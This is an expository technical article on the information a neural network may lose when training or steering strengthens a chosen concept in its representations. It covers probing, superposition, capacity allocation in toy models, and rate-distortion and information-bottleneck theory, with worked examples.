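# What a model gives up when training pushes it to represent a chosen concept

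## What it means to strengthen a concept, and what could be lost

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them to the next layer, until the last one produces the output. A layer's activations for an input are its representation of that input. The network learns to form these representations during training. They contain the information it has extracted from the input, often in a form that people cannot easily find. Developers therefore sometimes train or edit a network so that a chosen concept, such as harm or honesty, stands out more clearly in its representations. Because a layer has a limited size, the network may have to give up something else.

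Chat models sometimes invent names and citations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) attached a small classifier to such models. The classifier uses the activations of a late layer to compute the probability that each fragment of text belongs to something made up. In the simplest version, the classifier has no influence on the model. Another version adds adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model, and trains them together with the classifier. Training on the classifier's errors then changes the activations it uses, which pushes the model to represent "this is made up" more plainly. Afterwards the model may know fewer facts or write worse, or it may be as good as before at everything else.

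### Features, directions and probes

A feature is a property of the input that a representation may carry, such as "is in French". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines it as a function that assigns a number to every text, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. The chosen concept is the feature the developer wants to strengthen.

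Much of the research assumes that networks store features as directions. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, as long as the layer is wide, which enters the activations in proportion to the feature's value. With activations h, feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, and directions w₁, w₂ and so on:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

This is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds for many features but fails for some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists the days of the week among the exceptions, since some language models arrange them in a circle.

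To find out whether a layer carries a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the layer's activations as input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a translation model's first hidden layer carries the language of the input. The researcher feeds the layer's activations to the probe, compares its prediction with the true language, corrects the probe's weights and repeats this until the error stops falling. If the layer contained no information about the language, the error would stay high. A linear probe uses only one weighted sum of the activations, p = σ(w·h + b), where σ converts the result into a probability. Such probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that Google already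 uses probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A probe can score well by memorising words. If "run" is nearly always a verb in the training data, the probe can label it correctly without finding anything about verbs. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for this with a control task. They give each word a random label, train another probe on those labels, and subtract its score from the real probe's score.

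### Present, readable, used

A concept is present in a layer if some decoder, however complicated, predicts it better with the activations than without them. It is linearly readable if a linear probe can recover it. The model uses the concept if its output depends on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinctions as part of a longer scale of claims about features.

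Their smallest example shows that a linear decoder can read a feature poorly even when the representation contains it. Two independent yes-or-no features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, which is 1 when only f₁ occurs and −1 when only f₂ occurs. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately makes a mistake only when both features occur at once. If each feature occurs in one input out of a hundred, this decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance of either one. The best linear decoder accounts for at most half, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent.

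Sometimes the researcher has chosen the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes distinguished "black piece" from "white piece" with 62 to 75% accuracy, but distinguished "my piece" from "your piece" with 99% accuracy.

A model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found a great deal of information in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran this test on BERT, an older language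 model, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. When they removed fine-grained part-of-speech information, BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 65%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 94%, so the model evidently relied on parts of speech.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) got a different result with Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from training. Linear probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint on. But when Xun pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the answers moved no more than they did under random pushes in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. This was a simple edit at a single layer, and the models may use the same information along another direction. The result therefore shows only that pushing along a direction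 a probe can read doesn't always affect the answers more than a random push.

A model can also answer wrongly while a probe finds the right answer. In one setting in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer was right in 74% of the trials in which the model was wrong. Such a result doesn't show that the model lost the information in its last step, as *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) illustrates with a counterexample. Suppose a model always scores answer A at 0, and scores answer B at −1 when B is correct and at −2 when it is not. The model always picks A, so the information about B reaches the scores but doesn't affect the choice. A probe on the activations would be right on every one of the model's errors, but so would a decoder that used only the score for B. The paper also compared decoders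 trained on the final activations with decoders trained on the scores, in a Pythia model at the end of its training, and detected no advantage for the activations on the model's errors. A model that answers worse after someone has strengthened a concept may therefore still contain the knowledge it seems to have lost.

### What strengthening can and cannot add

Information theory limits what anyone can do to a representation. Its unit is the bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that disappear, on average, once one knows X. The data processing inequality states that no computation t on X can increase it:

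I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

A layer computes its activations from the input, so it cannot hold more information than the input does about the state of the world behind that input. What the model learned in training does not change this, because its weights are already fixed when the input arrives and are part of the computation t. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies the point to successive layers. If each layer depends only on the one before it, a powerful enough decoder could find in an earlier layer anything that a decoder can find in a later one. Neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina", since a good enough decoder could find a face in the retina's signals although the retina does not recognise faces.

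Computation can change how easy information is to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with an encrypted message. In principle the ciphertext determines the plain text, so both carry the same number of bits about any question. But a reader with ordinary computing resources learns almost nothing from the ciphertext and a great deal from the plain text. Xu and colleagues define a measure of information relative to the decoders an observer may use, and by this measure decryption creates information. *Data Checklist* (2024) similarly describes derived features as adding no new information but making existing information more usable.

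A network can strengthen a concept in three ways, alone or in combination. It can keep information about the concept that later layers would otherwise have dropped. It can reformat the information so that a linear probe can read it, where otherwise only a complicated decoder could. Or it can amplify the concept by lengthening its direction, so that the concept has a larger effect on the activations.

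Developers can strengthen a concept in several ways. They can weight the training loss so that errors on the concept count more. They can build in a concept layer, which forces the network's decision to pass through named concepts. They can add a probe to the training loss, as with the adapters above, or reward the model according to a probe's output. They can also steer the model without training it, by adding a direction to its activations while it runs.

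### What might go missing

The most serious loss is erasure, in which two inputs that used to produce different activations now produce the same ones, so later layers cannot distinguish them. Bits are the natural measure of this loss, although researchers can seldom count them directly in a large network.

Information can also stay in the layer but become harder to read. This is a problem for the model as well as the researcher, because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous activations, so it can pick up a linearly readable feature in a single step. Researchers usually measure how readable a yes-or-no feature is by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a probe scores a random example with the feature higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

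Interference is one cause of poor readability. In an example from Garg and colleagues, if the probe for "cat" also responds to the direction for "happy", every happy text raises or lowers the "cat" reading. This happens easily because networks often use superposition, storing more features than a layer has dimensions by letting directions overlap. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) show in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* that when one direction grows longer, it gains room in the layer at the expense of any directions it overlaps with, so the others lose nothing if it is at right angles to all of them.

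Finally, the model's outputs may change, with or without any loss of information. Masip and colleagues describe a feature that keeps all its room in a layer but rotates, while the next layer still reads along the old direction. Performance drops, and realigning the next layer restores it. Researchers measure the change in outputs with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence between the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the next piece of text. It is zero when the probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It rises whether the model improves or gets worse, so researchers also test the model's abilities. The most common test in the cases ahead is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of school and professional subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%.

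### When a loss is necessary

These losses can arise in two ways. Displacement is a loss of other information that even the best possible solution cannot avoid with a fixed budget of dimensions, bits or parameters, whichever is limited in the case at hand. A side effect is a loss that a better procedure could avoid with the same budget.

The difference is easy to state exactly. Let E be the error on everything other than the chosen concept. Let E*(B) be the smallest error that any network with budget B can reach, and E*(B,s) the smallest it can reach while representing the concept with strength s or more. Then

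displacement = E*(B,s) − E*(B)

Displacement is never negative, because the demand for strength s can only rule solutions out. It is zero whenever one of the best solutions already represents the concept that strongly. What an experimenter sees is another quantity, the error after the push minus the error before it:

E(after) − E(before) = displacement + [E(after) − E*(B,s)] − [E(before) − E*(B)]

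The term E(after) − E*(B,s) is the side effect. The term E(before) − E*(B) is the original model's room for improvement. This room can hide a real displacement, because a model that was far from its best may gain a concept without any measurable loss.

Common usage blurs the difference between a loss that occurred and one that was unavoidable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. That number is useful, but "tax" suggests an unavoidable loss, and a lower score after one training run doesn't show that other runs or other models would have the same loss.

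Side effects can be very large. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also removed part-of-speech information from BERT with an older, cruder method, which deleted 765 directions where the better one deleted 45. After either method, a probe could do little better than guess the part of speech. But word prediction accuracy fell to 15% with the cruder method, compared with 65% with the better one, and deleting 765 random directions did even more damage. Training can have side effects even when a model has enough room for all its features. In a simplified model that Masip and colleagues analyse, training on a new task leaves the features it does not involve intact. But if training includes weight decay, a standard setting that steadily shrinks a network's weights, those features fade.

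Showing that a loss is necessary therefore requires comparing the best achievable solution with the push to the best without it, at the same budget. A concept layer that adds parameters, for example, changes the budget. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) describes the trade-offs in networks that must do several tasks with limited capacity. The best achievable trade-offs form a curve, the Pareto front, along which one task can improve only at the expense of another. A network that has not reached the front could still improve on both. Garg and colleagues' work on how wide a layer must be is an example of the kind of proof needed to show necessity. They give a construction showing that a certain width suffices, and separately prove that no arrangement can work with a much smaller width.

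Because nobody can compute the best solution for a large language model, repeated failures to shrink the loss don't prove displacement, though they may make it more plausible. A better procedure that shrinks the loss at the same budget does prove that part of it was a side effect. Researchers can compare the two best solutions directly only in networks small enough for a full calculation.

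## A toy network in which one feature is made to matter more

For a few very small networks, researchers can work out the best solution and see how it changes as one feature becomes more important. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks of this kind to find out how a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. The input is a list x of n made-up feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

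h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ that stores feature i, b is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts.

How a network with two dimensions represents five features of unequal importance depends on how often the features occur. When they are always present, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and drops only the least important one. At 90%, it stores all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

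A version of the network without the ReLU has a loss of roughly this form:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length. The second sum measures interference, which grows as the features' directions overlap. In this version, storing more features than there are dimensions gives no benefit. The ReLU changes that by setting negative readings to zero. If two features point in opposite directions and only one is present, the false reading for the other is negative, so the ReLU removes it. The pair h = f₁ − f₂ in the previous section works this way, which is why it suits rare features.

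Elhage and colleagues also varied only one feature's frequency, starting with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon, each present in 5% of inputs. When they made that feature more frequent, so that it contributed more to the total error, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched to two pairs of opposite directions, and the fifth feature was not represented.

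Training often failed to find the best arrangement. Gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network's weights in small steps, has trouble moving from one geometry to another, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Developers of large models can rarely repeat training this way. Even in a network this simple, making one feature matter more could therefore degrade the representation of the others more than necessary.

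### How much of a layer one feature uses

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's share of a layer by its capacity:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If a direction is perpendicular to all the others, only its own term is nonzero, so its capacity is 1. Each member of an antipodal pair of equal length has a capacity of 1/2, each corner of a regular pentagon has 2/5, and a feature the layer does not store has 0. Shi and colleagues show that Elhage and colleagues had already used the same quantity, in a different form, under the name "feature dimensionality".

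Capacity also describes how well feature i can be read along its own direction, by computing Wᵢ·h. If the features are independent and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between this linear readout and the feature's true value. At a capacity of 0.2, the feature accounts for 20% of the variance in the readout, and interference accounts for the rest.

In a layer with D dimensions, the features' capacities add up to at most D. The pentagon reaches this limit, since 5 × 2/5 = 2. The best network also reaches it, and divides the capacity so that moving some from one feature to another would not lower the loss. All features with a capacity between 0 and 1 must then have the same marginal value, which is the drop in loss from a little more capacity. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above this common level when its capacity reaches 1, and it gets no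 capacity if its marginal value is below that level even when its capacity is 0.

Scherlis and colleagues need only two assumptions for this rule, that more capacity never raises the loss and that the network can divide the D dimensions among features in any way. Features share dimensions if each increase in capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before, but if each lowers it by more, the best network gives every feature either a whole dimension or none.

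### A model with an exact solution

To get numbers, Scherlis and colleagues chose a task that is easier to analyse than rebuilding the input. The network has to compute a single number,

y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ²

from N independent features with mean 0 and variance 1. It has D neurons, fewer than N. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the results and a constant. The importance vᵢ is a coefficient in the right answer, whereas Elhage and colleagues' Iᵢ is a weight on errors in the training loss. The cost of ignoring a feature is proportional to vᵢ², so doubling vᵢ makes ignoring it four times as costly.

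The average loss is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error in the features' own contributions. The second is interference, which comes from products xᵢxⱼ that appear in the network's output but not in the right answer. The number k is the kurtosis, here the average of xᵢ⁴, and it measures how rarely and strongly features fire. With the variance fixed at 1, a feature that is usually zero must take large values when it does fire, and the fourth power magnifies them. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a feature fires with probability p and is otherwise zero, and its values when it fires are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, then k is 1.8/p. For such a feature, a kurtosis of 20 means it fires in 9% of inputs.

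A larger k makes the first sum count for more relative to interference, so the best network tolerates more overlap. For k above 3 the best division is

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2] / (k − 3)

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. The number λ is the same for all features and takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D.

### Promoting one feature out of a hundred

Take N = 100 features, D = 20 dimensions and k = 20. The chosen feature has importance V and the other 99 have importance 1. While every feature has a capacity between 0 and 1, the formula for the chosen one becomes

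C₁ = V[(k − 3)D + 2N] / [(k − 3)(N − 1 + V)] − 2/(k − 3) = 540V / [17(99 + V)] − 2/17

and the others divide the remaining 20 − C₁ equally. The loss splits into one term per feature, so the same formulas also give the error that comes from each of the others.

| Importance V of the chosen feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each other feature | Error from each other feature, as a share of the error from ignoring it |
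|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 or less | 0 | 0.202 | 29.4% |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 29.6% |
| 2 | 0.511 | 0.197 | 30.0% |
| about 3.61 or more | 1 | 0.192 | 30.7% |

As V rises from 1 to 3.61, the chosen feature's capacity grows fivefold, while each of the other 99 features loses 4% of its capacity and the error from each rises by a little under 4%. Every row describes the best possible network with 20 dimensions, so this loss is displacement. Each feature loses little because the loss is spread across all 99.

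Raising V beyond 3.61 takes no more capacity from the other features. The chosen feature's direction is then perpendicular to all the others, so the network can lengthen it as much as the task requires without causing interference. Even if the chosen feature starts with no capacity, it can take at most one of the 20 dimensions from the others, or 5% of what they had. But it takes a strong push for the feature to fill that dimension: at V = 3.61, ignoring it would add 13 times as much to the loss as ignoring any other feature.

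The figures change only slightly with k when k is large. For extremely rare features, capacity becomes proportional to importance, and the chosen feature takes up a full dimension at a V of about 5.2 instead of 3.61. The other features still end up with a capacity of 0.192 each.

At a kurtosis of 3 or less, the returns to capacity no longer diminish, so the 20 most important features get a dimension each and the other 80 get none. Suppose V starts just below 1, so that 20 of the other features fill the layer. When V passes 1, the chosen feature gets a whole dimension and one of those 20 loses its own. The other features lose one dimension in total, the same as when a rare feature goes from nothing to a whole dimension. But with a rare feature, each of the other 99 loses about 5% of its capacity, whereas here one feature loses everything and the rest lose nothing. A developer who checks a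 handful of abilities afterwards could easily miss the one that was lost.

### What carries over to larger networks

The limit on the sum of capacities applies to any set of directions, so it holds for every layer of every network. A feature with a single direction has a capacity of at most 1. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, one dimension is 0.024% of the total. If such a layer divided its capacity as the toy network does, promoting one concept would take very little capacity from the other features. This is only an analogy, because the figure does not come from measuring a language model. Capacity also depends only on the directions. As Shi and colleagues point out, it does not determine how accurately a decoder can read a feature, whether the network uses the feature, or how large the loss on a task will be.

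In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that share dimensions overlap in one large block, so each bears a little of the loss. This even spread is less certain to carry over to the networks of Elhage and colleagues, which tend to form many small blocks, such as antipodal pairs, with no interference between blocks. The capacities within a fully used block add up to a whole number. If one feature in a pair takes over the pair's dimension, the other has to be represented elsewhere or not at all.

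How important a feature must be to get its own dimension also varies between networks. Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with six features and three dimensions. Their own network behaved as the formula predicts, and showed the same general pattern when they replaced the squaring with a ReLU. In Elhage and colleagues' network, a feature could still share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other feature.

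Real features are not independent either. A text about harm is more likely than most to mention weapons or medicine. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together. When there wasn't enough room for two such features, a and b, the network stored their sum and lost the difference between them. Promoting a concept might therefore blur its closest relatives, an effect the toy calculation cannot show. It might instead make them easier to recover, since Shi and colleagues describe later toy models in which the overlap between correlated features helps the network reconstruct them.

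A language model also has many layers, each with its own limited capacity, and a concept that gains capacity in one layer may not gain it in the next. The formula describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sharing or eviction in language models

A promoted concept would take a little from many features or everything from one, depending largely on how rarely features fire. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. With a dictionary of about a million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average fragment of text,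 so a typical feature fired less than once in 3,000 fragments. That is far into the range where the toy network shares. However, sparse autoencoders are trained to be sparse, so part of this rarity comes from the method.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, give more direct evidence that features share dimensions. They treated each item in a language model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that turns the last activations into predictions. In four families of open models, these matrices represented far more items than they had dimensions, and the squared overlaps between directions shrank roughly in proportion to 1/width. This evidence covers only the models' output layer, and vocabulary items are a crude stand-in for concepts such as honesty.

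Liu and colleagues also found that weight decay, along with rarity, affects whether a network stores a feature. They used a toy network much like Elhage and colleagues' and varied only the weight decay, keeping the data the same. With strong decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rest. With weak or negative decay, it stored nearly all of them with some overlap, and its loss was lower at the same width. So a training setting can make a network drop features that it has room to keep in superposition. In such a network, the loss of a feature would be at least partly a side effect of weight decay.

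### Tests of the capacity account in trained networks

Researchers have since tested parts of the capacity account in trained networks, but no test raised the importance of one feature and then measured the capacity of all the others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the idea that networks allocate capacity by importance. It models a network with N neurons as dividing a budget proportional to N among features of steadily decreasing importance. Extra budget makes a feature stand out more clearly in a single neuron, with diminishing returns. The model predicts that larger networks give more features a neuron of their own, but that the number of such features grows more slowly than the network and the remaining features stay mixed together.

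To find clean neurons, Dravid and colleagues looked for pairs of neurons that respond alike in separately trained models. They reasoned that a neuron devoted to one feature should recur across models, while a neuron that mixes many features should not. In language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, the number of recurring neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. The recurring neurons also became more selective in larger models. In language models, for example, their outputs favoured a smaller set of words, while the other neurons remained unselective. Both results fit the prediction, but the researchers assumed the curve of importances rather than measuring it, and their measures of selectivity are proxies.

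Their model also casts some doubt on the plateau in the worked example. It scores a feature by the ratio of its signal to the interference in its best neuron, which has no upper limit. By their formula, a feature whose importance keeps rising would keep taking more of the budget. Whether promoting a concept uses at most one dimension therefore depends on how much of the budget a clean feature is assumed to need.

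Calculations of capacity in trained networks have given mixed results. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) calculated capacities in small networks trained on logical formulas, treating each clause as a feature, and reported less interference when a network had more neurons for the same number of parameters. But capacities are a poor guide to how well a network performs. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) compared networks trained on 100 examples with correct or shuffled labels. The spread of capacities in their last layers was similar, but the error on new data was 6.3 with correct labels and 9.5 with shuffled ones.

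Masip and colleagues tracked capacities in an image model that learned five tasks one after another. Accuracy on the old tasks fell and the old features' directions became shorter, but the overlap between the most important features hardly changed. When the researchers rebuilt the output layer to match the changed directions, accuracy recovered only for the first task, so most of the damage was in the representation. In two earlier layers, the features they tracked gained capacity. This was one small demonstration with estimated features, but the results do not look like a fixed amount of capacity moving from old features to new ones.

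A layer may also have capacity to spare, in which case pushing it towards a new property need not reduce its other contents. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively holds, a different quantity from Cᵢ. They then trained image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. The number of features rose on simple tasks with ample capacity and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks.

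Even then, the loss may partly depend on the order of training. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) proposes that in small models, updates from frequent tasks undo what the model has learned about a rare task before that task appears again. To test this, the researchers added examples of one task at the same average rate, either a few at a time or in larger batches further apart. The model learned the task less well when the gaps were long. Since the number of examples was the same, a schedule with shorter gaps would have avoided that part of the loss.

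## A compressed signal that must also reveal a label

The toy networks ran short of dimensions. A representation can also run short of bits, and for simple signals researchers can calculate the best solution in that case too. They use rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded and which underlies lossy compression. An encoder turns a signal X into a message, and a decoder uses the message to produce a reconstruction X̂. The rate is the number of bits the message keeps about the signal, and the distortion is the average error of the reconstruction. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the rate-distortion function as the lowest rate that keeps the average error within D:

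R(D) = min I(X;X̂), subject to average error ≤ D

Take a Gaussian signal, one whose values follow a bell curve, with variance σ² and squared error as the distortion. Then

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), or equivalently D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

Each additional bit divides the error by four. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that no other signal with the same variance needs more bits than a Gaussian one to reach the same error. The formula describes the best code, which must encode many samples together. At a variance of 1, it gives an error of 0.25 for one bit per sample. A simpler code that keeps only the sign of each sample has an error of 0.36. The extra 0.11 is a side effect, since a better code avoids it with the same number of bits.

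### One component with more weight

Suppose a signal has two independent Gaussian components, each with a variance of 1, and a code can spend 2 bits on them. One component is the chosen concept, and errors on it count w times as much as errors on the other. The best code minimises

w · 2^(−2R₁) + 2^(−2R₂), with R₁ + R₂ = 2

At the best split, shifting a little of the rate from one component to the other doesn't change the total weighted error. This happens when the two weighted errors are equal, so R₁ − R₂ = ½ log₂ w. Each fourfold increase in the weight widens the gap by one bit, until the other component has no bits left. The table also covers a larger signal, in which the concept and 100 other components share 101 bits.

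| Weight of the concept | Two components: bits for concept and other | Two components: errors of concept and other | 101 components: error of concept | 101 components: error of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.125 and 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.2535 |
| 16 | 2 and 0 | 0.0625 and 1 | 0.016 | 0.2570 |

In the small signal, a weight of 16 leaves no bits for the other component. The decoder can only output that component's average, so the error equals its full variance, and heavier weights change nothing. In the large signal, a weight of 4 takes about a hundredth of a bit from each of the others and raises its error by 1.4%. Over all 100 components, these increases add up to 0.35, which is more than the 0.25 that the single other component loses in the small signal, so spreading the loss over more components does not reduce the total.

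In the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, a promoted feature takes at most one dimension. The number of bits a promoted component can take has no such limit, because another bit always makes a continuous number more accurate. But the error of the other 100 components grows only as w^(1/101), where w is the weight on the promoted component, so doubling that error would take a weight of 2¹⁰¹.

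If the components have different variances, the best code follows a rule called reverse water-filling, derived in lecture slides from Linköping University. The code sets a level λ and gives every component with a variance above λ just enough bits to bring its error down to λ. The other components get none. If the components are weighted, the rule uses each variance multiplied by its weight. At low rates, as *Analog-to-Digital Compression* (2018) notes, the best code sends nothing about the lowest-variance components. The rule also covers correlated components once the code has re-expressed them as uncorrelated combinations, a step described in *On the Gaussian-Quadratic Rate-Distortion Function for Vector Sources with Individual Distortion Constraints* (2026).

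Promoting a concept raises the level, so some components may lose all their bits, though they had very few to begin with. In the large signal, a weight of 4 raises the level from 0.25 to 0.2535, and a component with a variance between those two values would have had less than a hundredth of a bit before. In the toy network with frequent features, by contrast, one feature lost a whole dimension at once.

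### The information bottleneck

In rate-distortion theory, someone has to choose the error measure, and the choice decides which parts of the signal survive. Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a target Y instead, and looking for the code X̃ that carries the most information about Y for the bits it keeps about X. This code minimises

I(X̃;X) − β I(X̃;Y)

β sets how many bits about the signal one bit about the target is worth. At β = 0 the best code maps every signal to the same point, and as β grows the code keeps finer detail. The paper's main example is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave, so if the words are the target, a code can be very short and still lose nothing about them. If the target is the speaker's identity, the same recording needs a different code.

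The method discards information that does not help predict the target. Suppose the signal is two independent coin flips, a and b, and the target is a. A code that keeps both flips scores 2 − β, one that keeps only a scores 1 − β, and one that keeps nothing scores 0. Lower is better, so the best code never keeps b, and it keeps a only when β is above 1. Tishby and colleagues prove more generally that the best code depends only on the target's probabilities given the signal. If two signals give the same probabilities, the code does not distinguish them.

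The loss of b is displacement only if the layer lacks room for both a and b. If it can hold only one bit and has to keep a, it must drop b. With room for two bits, it could keep both, and it drops b only because the objective penalises every bit. Most ways of strengthening a concept include no such penalty. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this point about image classifiers with concept layers, where a component trained to predict its concept could still encode the entire input.

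### A limit on uncertainty about a label

A developer who strengthens a concept in a general-purpose model usually wants the model to keep everything else as well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints*, combine the two demands in the rate-distortion-classification function:

R(D,C) = min I(X;X̂), subject to average error ≤ D and H(S|X̂) ≤ C

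Here S is the label, and H(S|X̂) is the uncertainty about the label that remains given the reconstruction. The function reduces to R(D) without the limit on this uncertainty, and becomes the information bottleneck without the limit on the error.

Wang and colleagues solved the problem exactly for a Gaussian signal with one component and a label that is itself a Gaussian number, with correlation ρ to the signal. Let g be the number of bits about the label that the code has to supply, which is the initial uncertainty minus C. Their solution is then equivalent to

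R(D,C) = max{ ½ log₂(σ²/D), −½ log₂[1 − (1 − 2^(−2g))/ρ²] }

The first term is the rate the error limit requires, and the second is the rate the label limit requires. The code needs the larger of the two, not their sum, because the same bits serve both purposes.

With a correlation of 0.8, for example, the signal contains 0.74 bits about the label. A code that spends 1 bit on the signal has an error of 0.25 and reveals 0.47 of those bits. If the developer asks for 0.47 bits about the label or fewer, the label limit is inactive and requires no extra bits. If the developer asks for 0.6, the code needs 1.54 bits, and the error on the signal falls to 0.12. The required code length rises steeply near the 0.74-bit maximum, and revealing 0.73 bits about the label would take 3.76 bits.

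Wang and colleagues call the two limits "antagonistic" because at most one of them determines the rate at a time. The word is somewhat misleading for a signal with one component, because at any fixed rate a single code achieves both the smallest error and the least uncertainty about the label. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Rate-Distortion-Classification Representations for Lossy Compression*, prove a related result for the same kind of signal. One encoder can serve any set of paired limits on error and label uncertainty, with a different decoder for each pair, and it needs no more bits than the most demanding pair requires.

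A conflict appears when the signal has a second component that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the two components again share 2 bits, and the label has a correlation of 0.8 with the first. An even split reveals 0.47 bits about the label. To reveal 0.6 bits, the first component needs 1.54, which leaves 0.46 for the second and raises its error from 0.25 to 0.53. The most any code can reveal is 0.66 bits, when the first component gets both bits. With 100 unrelated components instead of one, and 101 bits to share, revealing 0.6 bits about the label raises the error of each unrelated component to only 0.252, and revealing 0.73 raises it to 0.26. *An Indirect Rate-Distortion Characterization for Semantic Sources* (2022) treats a more general problem, where a code must recover both an observed Gaussian signal and a hidden state behind it. Under a condition on how the two are related, the solution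 is again a weighted form of reverse water-filling.

Many concepts that developers care about are yes-or-no labels, such as whether a text is harmful. The number of extra bits needed to keep such a label has a simple upper limit, because an encoder can always use the best code for the signal and append the label. *PrismQuant* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for signals drawn from a mixture of Gaussian sources, where the label identifies the source. Keeping the label exactly adds at most H(C)/n bits per component, where n is the number of components and H(C) is the label's entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify it. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy. Taking that bit evenly from 101 components that share 101 bits would raise the error of each from 0.25 to 0.2535.

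### Two conditions for displacement

These results give two conditions under which a concept must displace other information. First, the rate limit has to bind, meaning that the best code already uses all its bits and would have a larger error with fewer. Otherwise, the encoder can add the concept without removing anything. Second, the information the best code keeps must not already imply the concept as strongly as the developer demands. If it does, the encoder doesn't need to add anything.

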